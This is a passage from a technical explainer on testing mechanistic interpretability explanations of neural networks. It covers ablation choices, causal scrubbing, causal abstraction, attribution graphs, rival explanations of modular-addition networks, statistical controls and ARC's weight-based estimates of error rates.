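If we average the logit differences first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence and then average, it recovers 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gives the higher score for the IOI circuit. Neither average shows that the circuit was wrong about both sentences. On the IOI circuit, the middle half of the sentence scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend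 reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

No ablation method is right for every purpose, because the method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next. The IOI circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. Ablating with zeros would remove that information too, so a faithful circuit would need more parts. A score like 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

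### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far only check which parts belong to the circuit. We could describe every IOI head wrongly and the circuit would get the same three scores. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests the description of each part. If the explanation is right, we should be able to replace a part's activation with any other that is equivalent under the explanation, without harming the model's performance.

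Two small networks each add three digits, a, b and c. Each network has two neurons, u and v, and outputs u + v. In the left-first network, u = a + b and v = c. In the right-first network, u = b + c and v = a. Both always give the right total, so we can't tell them apart from their answers. We want to test the explanation that u holds the sum of the first two digits and v holds the third.

1. Pick an input, here (1, 2, 3). Both networks normally answer 6.
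2. Find the inputs on which u should have the same value according to the explanation. These are the inputs whose first two digits add up to 3. Pick one at random, such as (0, 3, 7), and copy u from it.
3. Do the same for v, which the explanation says depends only on the third digit. Any input that ends in 3 will do, such as (5, 8, 3).
4. Compute the output from the copied activations and compare it with the original answer.

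| | Copied from | Left-first network | Right-first network |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (0, 3, 7) | 3 | 10 |
| v | (5, 8, 3) | 3 | 5 |
| Output | | 6 | 15 |

The explanation passes for the left-first network and fails for the other. In a deeper network, we would work back from the output to the input, making the same kind of swap at each step. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, we replace its activation with the one it has on a random input. We repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

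Vague explanations pass this test more easily. "u depends on all three digits" passes for both networks because it lets us copy u only from an identical input. Redwood Research found the same trade-off between specificity and score in a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance on shuffled labels, two partial versions of their explanation scored 88% and 84%. The full version, which was more specific about where the heads get their information, scored 72%.

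They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35% of the performance. When they revised it to let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and receive information by additional routes, it recovered 86%. The revised explanation is more accurate but much less simple. Without a test of the whole explanation, few people would have known how much the simpler one missed.

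Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If angry customers in the test messages always write in capitals, the method can't distinguish an anger detector from a capitals detector. An explanation can also score too high because it omits parts that suppress the behaviour, like the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI circuit and causal scrubbing, later wrote that his team stopped doing interpretability research partly because of the results. Causal scrubbing had also given the IOI explanation mediocre scores, and he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He thought few people had adopted the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Someone who replied to him had used it on explanations of tiny networks that do modular arithmetic, and those explanations scored well.

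### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should change nothing. We can also make a swap that should change the answer, and check that the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Causal abstraction is based on this second kind of test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

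The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. We run the two adding networks on (1, 2, 3), but replace u with its value from a run on (2, 6, 1). If u holds the sum of the first two digits, it should be 8, and the output should be 8 + 3 = 11. The left-first network does output 11. The right-first network gets u = 6 + 1 = 7 and outputs 7 + 1 = 8, so the explanation is wrong for that network.

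We repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. With digits chosen at random, it is 100% for the left-first network and about 7% for the other. In the other network, the prediction is correct only if a − c is the same in both inputs. The choice of inputs can therefore decide the result. If every test input had the same first and last digit, a − c would always be zero and the wrong explanation would also score 100%.

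To test a whole algorithm, we need to do this for each of its variables, separately and together. Most experiments on language models test one variable at a time. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether two models add by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and outputs 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is zero. If we copy that zero into the first sum, the algorithm outputs 32, and a model that works this way should too.

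The researchers didn't find good evidence that either model carries digits when adding. Gemma 2 did no better than chance. In Llama 3.1, the best layer gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, which the researchers call only faint signs of success. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry in a form that the methods couldn't find. The results were much better for multiple-choice questions, where a variable for the position of the right answer scored between 91% and 100% in the best layer of each of three models.

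Before running such a test, we have to decide which part of the network to match with each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if we test the wrong matches, we can miss a structure that is there. Distributed alignment search, the most successful method in the benchmark, searches for the match automatically by training a set of directions so that swapping activations along them gives the predicted answers as often as possible.

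A more powerful search scores higher but can also find things the model doesn't use. In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team allowed the match to be nonlinear. On a test of facts about cities in Llama 3.1, this raised the average score for the continent variable from 75% to 83%, but a simpler version of the team's method scored 84%, so the extra flexibility wasn't needed here. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that nonlinear methods like this one may be able to find almost any variable in a network. There are also proofs that an unrestricted search makes causal abstraction trivial to satisfy.

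### Attribution graphs

We can start with one prompt and trace how the network got its answer, rather than starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An attribution graph does this by showing which features influenced which others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Researchers using it found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

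The first step is to build a replacement model that is easier to interpret. It keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to predict the MLP layers' outputs rather than reconstruct its own input. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

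The replacement makes mistakes, so the researchers adjust it to match the original model on the prompt they want to explain. If an MLP layer adds 5.0 along some direction and the active features account for only 4.2, an error node supplies the missing 0.8. The researchers also fix the attention patterns and a rescaling step at their values on that prompt. Each feature's influence on a later one is then a simple multiplication, and the influences on a feature add up. The graph connects the input tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits, and the researchers remove the weakest connections to make it readable.

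The error nodes guarantee that the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph hasn't explained the answer. The graph also can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model, as when they swapped Texas for California. A successful experiment supports the main steps on that prompt, but the model may handle another prompt differently. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

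Researchers can check the method on a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The mechanism was known from 2023, when Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the start of the war and lower the scores of earlier ones.

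Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features, made a graph for the 1711 prompt and examined the most influential features on prompts with other start years. Several were clearly relevant. The feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" responded to later dates in a series, even in Roman numerals. But it mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of when the war began, so it would raise the score of 1762 for a war that started in 1790. Another feature affected the scores only when the start year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even years after odd ones and was also active in phrases like "pros and cons".

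The method found relevant features without anyone specifying where to look, but someone with only this graph would probably not have found the neat mechanism from 2023. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of the distracting features. The scores also measure each feature alone, so they may miss how features correct one another. The transcoder may also split up the calculation in a way that the model doesn't.

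### Tests with an answer key

The 2023 mechanism came from an investigation, so it could be incomplete. Researchers can get a reliable mechanism to test explanations against by building the network themselves. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, without any training.

Even then, which connections count as part of the circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network that reads a string of characters and reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One attention head needs the current position in the string, which it gets through a connection from the input. This position information is the same for every string, so replacing it with the value from another string changes nothing, which suggests that the connection isn't part of the circuit. But replacing it with zero makes the network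 fail, which suggests that it is.

An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods against the zero version of the circuit, although the methods relied on swapping values between inputs. The methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the matching version and had all three score connections directly, the methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

For one test in their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the IOI task with a circuit they had chosen, so the correct answer was known. Each search method ranks the model's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. It uses gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of patching each connection.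 Measuring the effects directly, by patching every connection one at a time, scored only 0.28.

For ordinary models there is no key, so the benchmark measures how closely circuits of different sizes match the full model. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the connections, with 0 for no better than ablating everything and 1 for a perfect match. The circuit-model distance is

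CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

which is the average distance from a perfect match over all sizes. On GPT-2 Small, patching each connection had a CMD of 0.02, the best of any method, although it did worst on the model with the key. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when we remove many together. Whatever the reason, a circuit can match a model's behaviour closely without being good evidence that the search method finds the right connections.

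CMD also gives little weight to the small circuits that people could hope to understand. If every circuit with less than 5% of the connections failed completely and every larger one matched perfectly, the CMD would be only 0.05.

Newer methods have improved some of these scores. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One of the best discards connections that help in some samples and hurt in others. It scored 0.02 on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09. There was no clear winner, and the published results don't include scores for the new methods on the model with the answer key. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported results for RelP, another gradient-based method, which they had adapted to the benchmark. It had the best CMD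 for Llama 3.1 on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

All of these scores measure how well a method locates a circuit, and a method could find every connection without explaining what the connections do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which AI agents have to explain the parts of known circuits. Famous circuits are unsuitable for such a test because an agent that explains one correctly may have read the paper about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the IOI circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

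According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit research has also largely stuck to a few standard tasks because other data is hard to turn into suitable pairs of prompts. Good results on IOI sentences may not carry over to a refund model that reads whole messages.

A method that fails a test with a known answer, such as recovering a circuit we built ourselves, is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence about how the method will do on networks that learned on their own. Compiled circuits are small, and their programs specify what each part is for, but ordinary training doesn't have to produce circuits that tidy. GPT-2 Small, for example, learned backup name movers, and a method could recover every compiled circuit perfectly without having to deal with anything like them.

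## Ruling out chance results and rival explanations

Two different explanations of the same network can both pass every test we give them. Researchers have studied this problem closely in small networks that do modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

### Clock and Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and start again at 113. They concluded that it turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. A number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), its position on a circle, where w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then combines the positions of a and b:

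cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It scores each possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

On a clock face, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

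If the 113 numbers were evenly spaced in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, a very small margin. The network therefore uses five circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so if the circles count equally, its total is 5, while the next number up totals about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for this account. A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles from the logits made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five contributions reduced its prediction error by 70%.

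Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported a different algorithm in similar networks that added numbers from 0 to 58. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, always giving both numbers the same weight. The constant-attention network seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15° from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by doubling the angle. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, and the earlier one Clock.

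Pizza has a weakness that Clock doesn't. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when the numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

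Both networks answered every sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to tell them apart.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| How much the right answer's logit varies between pairs with the same difference, compared with all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| How similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two numbers' positions | 99% | 33% |
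| Accuracy when only one circle remains | Falls to zero at certain differences | Doesn't depend on the difference |

If the network uses Pizza, the value in the first row should be low because Pizza's score depends on the difference between the numbers. The value in the second row should be high because a midpoint depends on both numbers in the same way.

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula, apparently the wrong one, still explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a good partial explanation.

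Even the distinction between Clock and Pizza is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons in hundreds of trained networks and in two published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each design. In both published networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, as expected for Pizza. They conclude that the two designs use the same algorithm and that Clock doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single account of both designs, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers. But the two published networks still differed clearly on Zhong's measurements, so their later steps may differ, at least in degree. Whether that makes them two algorithms depends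 on how detailed we want the explanation to be.

A single step can also have rival explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running the MLP layer on every input. This shows that the layer doubles the angle but doesn't explain how it does so.

A network may also seem to have no simple explanation because we are describing it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 2 × 6. When we order the numbers by exponent, the networks use only a few frequencies. Researchers had ordered them by size, which made the networks seem to use every possible frequency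 at once and suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

### How many explanations pass

We can check far more of the possible explanations in a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logic functions. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and, like the counting network, reports whether two switches are set differently.

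"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tests whether the evidence and the field's own criteria single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. It tests two strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit that does the task and then interprets its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that match its variables, as in causal abstraction.

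| Strategy | Criteria | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what | The circuit alone gives every right answer, and each neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 45,543 interpretations of 85 circuits |
| What-then-where | Swapping activations always has the effect the algorithm predicts | 159 matches for two algorithms |

Two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly. One checks whether at least one of two switches is on, but not both. The other checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first.

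Increasing the network's size from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

These counts exaggerate the number of different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. Some of the circuits would also fail stricter tests, such as the completeness test, because they only had to give the right answers and could leave out backup parts. But the problem may not disappear in larger networks. In one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

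The counting network shows how checking scores as well as answers can separate two explanations. Suppose the first neuron either counts the switches that are on or only indicates whether any switch is on. We copy its activation from a run with both switches on into a run with one switch on. The answer is still "different", as both explanations predict, but the score for "different" rises from 1 to 2. The counting explanation predicts this rise, while the other predicts no change.

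### When any algorithm fits any network

The number of rival explanations also depends on how freely we can match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any mapping at all, causal abstraction can match practically any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs never produce identical activations in a layer, and that every answer is reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

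Under these assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. Each input produces unique activations, so the mapping can identify the input from them and work out what value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the mapping can give the explanation a perfect score by picking activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on real networks, using the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The test sentences were new but used names from the mappings' training data. Accuracy was low on names outside that data, so the mappings had probably learned something about particular names.

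The usual reply is to restrict the mappings. Distributed alignment search, for example, allows only linear ones, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions. Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter model through training and found that the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas the most flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start.

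Allowing only linear mappings assumes that networks store information along directions. If a network stores a variable in another form, a linear search may miss it, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other forms. Linear mappings also sometimes did better than the network itself, so some of their performance may come from the mapping rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping can be.

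Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early theories in which a brain carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the steps of a program. Critics argued that this was far too easy to satisfy, and David Chalmers responded by also requiring the right causal relations between the brain's parts. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions like this are best approached through prediction and generalisation. That standard is reasonable here, and the flexible mapping that failed on new names wouldn't meet it.

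*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matching intervention, this may not show which parts of the network represent which variable. To establish that, we also have to assign each variable its own separate group of parts.

### Controls

We can often find out whether a method produces convincing results from nothing by using it where there is nothing to find.

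| Control | What we do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network | The score stays about the same |
| Random directions | Replace the proposed direction with random ones | They have a similar effect |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels to the inputs at random and train the probe again | The probe still does well |
| Held-out inputs | Test on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation | The score drops sharply |

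In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words activated it. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

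A random network can still give each token a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word that a language model can easily describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time it appeared, the description scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares SAEs with random baselines.

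Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. Suppose a probe reads 1,000 activations from the refund model and we train it on 200 messages, half of them angry. It can usually fit those messages perfectly even if we shuffle the labels, so perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that the model represents anger. On new messages, the probe trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time. If it does much better, the training and test messages probably overlap.

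Held-out inputs have to differ from the original inputs in ways that could expose a problem. In Sutter's experiment, the problem appeared only in sentences with new names, not in new sentences that reused the same names. For the refund model, we might hold out whole product types, or all messages from certain customers.

### The cost of searching

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 neurons in the refund model to see which ones affect approvals, and the test has a 1% false positive rate. Even if none of the neurons has an effect, about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one will pass is over 99.99%.

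If five neurons do affect approvals and the test detects four of them, about 10 of the other 995 will still pass by chance. The investigator then has about 14 neurons, most of them spurious, though a graph of any one might look convincing.

The investigator could require stronger evidence. A false positive rate of 0.001% per neuron would keep the chance of any spurious find to about 1%, but the test would also miss more of the real neurons. The investigator could instead test the 14 neurons again on new messages. On average, 0.1 of the spurious neurons and about three of the four real ones would pass again.

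Researchers can easily run 1,000 tests without noticing. Someone who tries steering with every combination of 32 layers, 4 positions in the text and 8 strengths has run 1,024 tests, even if they report only the best result. A report should therefore include the number of combinations the researchers tried.

If the search is complicated, we can repeat all of it with shuffled labels. Suppose we search every layer for the best anger probe. We then repeat the search 99 times, shuffling the labels each time and recording the best score. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the real search would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99 shuffled ones.

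### Two proposals from 2026

Controls can rule out chance, but a real effect may still have several explanations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) approach this problem by asking whether two networks work the same way, without first having to specify how they work. They call this relation interpretive equivalence.

They begin by making variants of each network. To do this, they change parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If its own variant is always closer, the two networks work differently and the score is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, the networks are indistinguishable and the score is 1. For example, if 10 rounds give 20 comparisons and the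 network's own variant is closer in 12 of them, the score is

1 − |12/10 − 1| = 0.8

Sun and Toneva tested this on hand-coded transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

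They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which parts are outside the circuit, and a mistake about that could produce misleading variants. It also can't distinguish between two explanations that fit both networks equally well.

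Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring mechanisms, along with a starting point, Principle 0, which is to always ask how much of a result depends on how we measured it.

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
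4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts work together.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

For the fourth principle, they give an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two sides might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the movement was due. This suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. The experiment was informative because the rival explanations predicted different results.

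The fifth principle helps when separately trained SAEs find different features in the same activations. The individual features may vary between SAEs while the space of directions they cover stays much the same, in which case a claim about that space is safer than a claim about any single feature. The principles are a useful list of questions, but they set no standard for how many rival explanations to test or how well an explanation must perform.

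### When a rival matters

If the aim is to predict behaviour, rival explanations are harmless when they give the same predictions on every input we care about. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Rivals become a problem when the inputs change. Explanations based on counting and on subtracting give the same predictions for every pair of switches, but different ones for dials set to 2 and 0. We should look for inputs that separate the rivals in this way and run the network on them.

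A rival explanation is a more direct problem when the aim is to find features, because the claim is about what the network represents. Suppose one dictionary has an item for anger, another has separate items for insults and threats, and both pass the same tests. We can say that the refund model represents something in this area, but we can't say that "anger" is one of its own units.

Whether we need to rule out rival explanations of a hidden mechanism depends on our goal. An auditor looking for a planted phrase can test a candidate by sending it to the model, so several explanations of how the phrase works can all lead to the right answer. Disabling the mechanism is harder because a second circuit may also produce the phrase's effect, so the auditor has to try the phrase again after the repair.

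## Predicting behaviour from the weights

If we want to predict behaviour, we can judge an explanation by whether it lets us calculate from the weights how well the network performs. This standard comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and is the strictest in the field. Few published explanations meet it. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification shows which attention heads help GPT-2 Small choose the right name, but nobody has used it to calculate from the weights that the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time.

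### Deducing a number instead of sampling

A mechanistic estimate is a estimate of a network's average behaviour, such as its accuracy, deduced from its weights. Sampling instead means running the network on random inputs and assuming that other inputs would give similar results. An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how differently the two approaches use the same evidence.

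Suppose a network reads 100 on/off switches and outputs a number, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that the average output is 0. We run it on 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and get 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would be about 1. A mechanistic estimator is allowed to count only the settings it has checked, so its estimate stays very close to 0 until it finds something in the weights that explains why the outputs are 1. This restriction forces the estimate to depend on the reason for the behaviour, though it looks perverse. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling.

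The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) uses two scores for such estimates. The first is squared error for a given amount of computation. If N random runs of a network give results with variance V, the expected squared error of their average is V/N. For a network that is right 90% of the time, 100 runs leave a typical error of 3 percentage points, and it takes 400 runs to halve that. A good mechanistic estimate has a smaller error than sampling for the same amount of computation. We can make a poor estimate without looking at the weights, for example by guessing that a network choosing between ten answers is right 10% of the time.

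The second score, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The result of a yes-or-no check carries one bit of surprise if both outcomes were equally likely. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as guessing 1,000 coin tosses correctly, which is 1,000 bits. If 40 such checks on the weights are enough to deduce all the answers, the total surprise falls to 40 bits.

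ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights would perform as well, training supplied about 40 bits. If an explanation has a higher total, it leaves part of the network's success to luck.

### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0. The networks are recurrent, meaning they use the same weights at every step and carry their neurons' values from each step to the next.

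The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. It has two neurons, u and v. We can rescale them without changing the output, and the first step is then

u = ReLU(x₀), v = ReLU(−x₀)

At the second step, the neurons take new values:

u′ = ReLU(x₁ − pu + qv), v′ = ReLU(−x₁ + ru − sv)

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The network reports that x₁ is the smaller number if

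Δ = Bv′ − Au′

is positive, where A and B are positive numbers that come from the output weights.

If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, u′ would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v′ would be ReLU(x₀ − x₁). These are the same two neurons as in the subtracting network, so the answer would always be right. ARC built this version by hand. Training only came close to it, so we need to find where the trained network goes wrong.

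Each ReLU is either active or at zero, which divides the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, Δ follows a single linear formula.

| Active at the second step | Δ when x₀ is positive | Δ when x₀ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Only v′ | B(rx₀ − x₁) | B(sx₀ − x₁) |
| Both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Only u′ | A(px₀ − x₁) | A(qx₀ − x₁) |

The answer is always right when only one neuron is active. For example, if x₀ is positive and only v′ is active, then x₁ is below px₀ and therefore below x₀. Δ is positive, as it should be. The same reasoning works for the other three regions of this kind.

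Mistakes can happen only when both neurons are active. There the network should change its answer along the line x₁ = x₀, but it does so where the two terms of Δ cancel. ARC found that the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ in these regions differ by only about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The actual line and the correct one are therefore about 1/4,096 of a radian apart. There is one such gap for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

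1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

Even a rough estimate of this number by sampling takes far more computation. If the error rate is e, the standard error from N runs, as a fraction of e, is √((1 − e)/(eN)). For e = 1/13,000, we need about 52,000 runs to bring this relative error down to 50%. We would then expect four mistakes, give or take two. The deduction takes a handful of operations, and comparing the coefficients more precisely would make it almost exact.

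ARC's surprise tally for the explanation is as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which works for any weights | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten weights and whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1 | 14 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |
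| Total | 40 |

The four bits in the third row look unnecessary, because in those regions the ratio of the coefficients is just r, s, p or q, and the second row already covers whether these are above or below 1. The total could therefore be about 36. A bigger problem is that nobody measured how many bits of optimisation training used. ARC judges 40 plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal, and its verdict of full understanding rests on that judgement.

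The argument also works by checking every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a long list of numbers, the checks would require more bits than the weights contain and take longer than sampling.

### Why 432 parameters are too many

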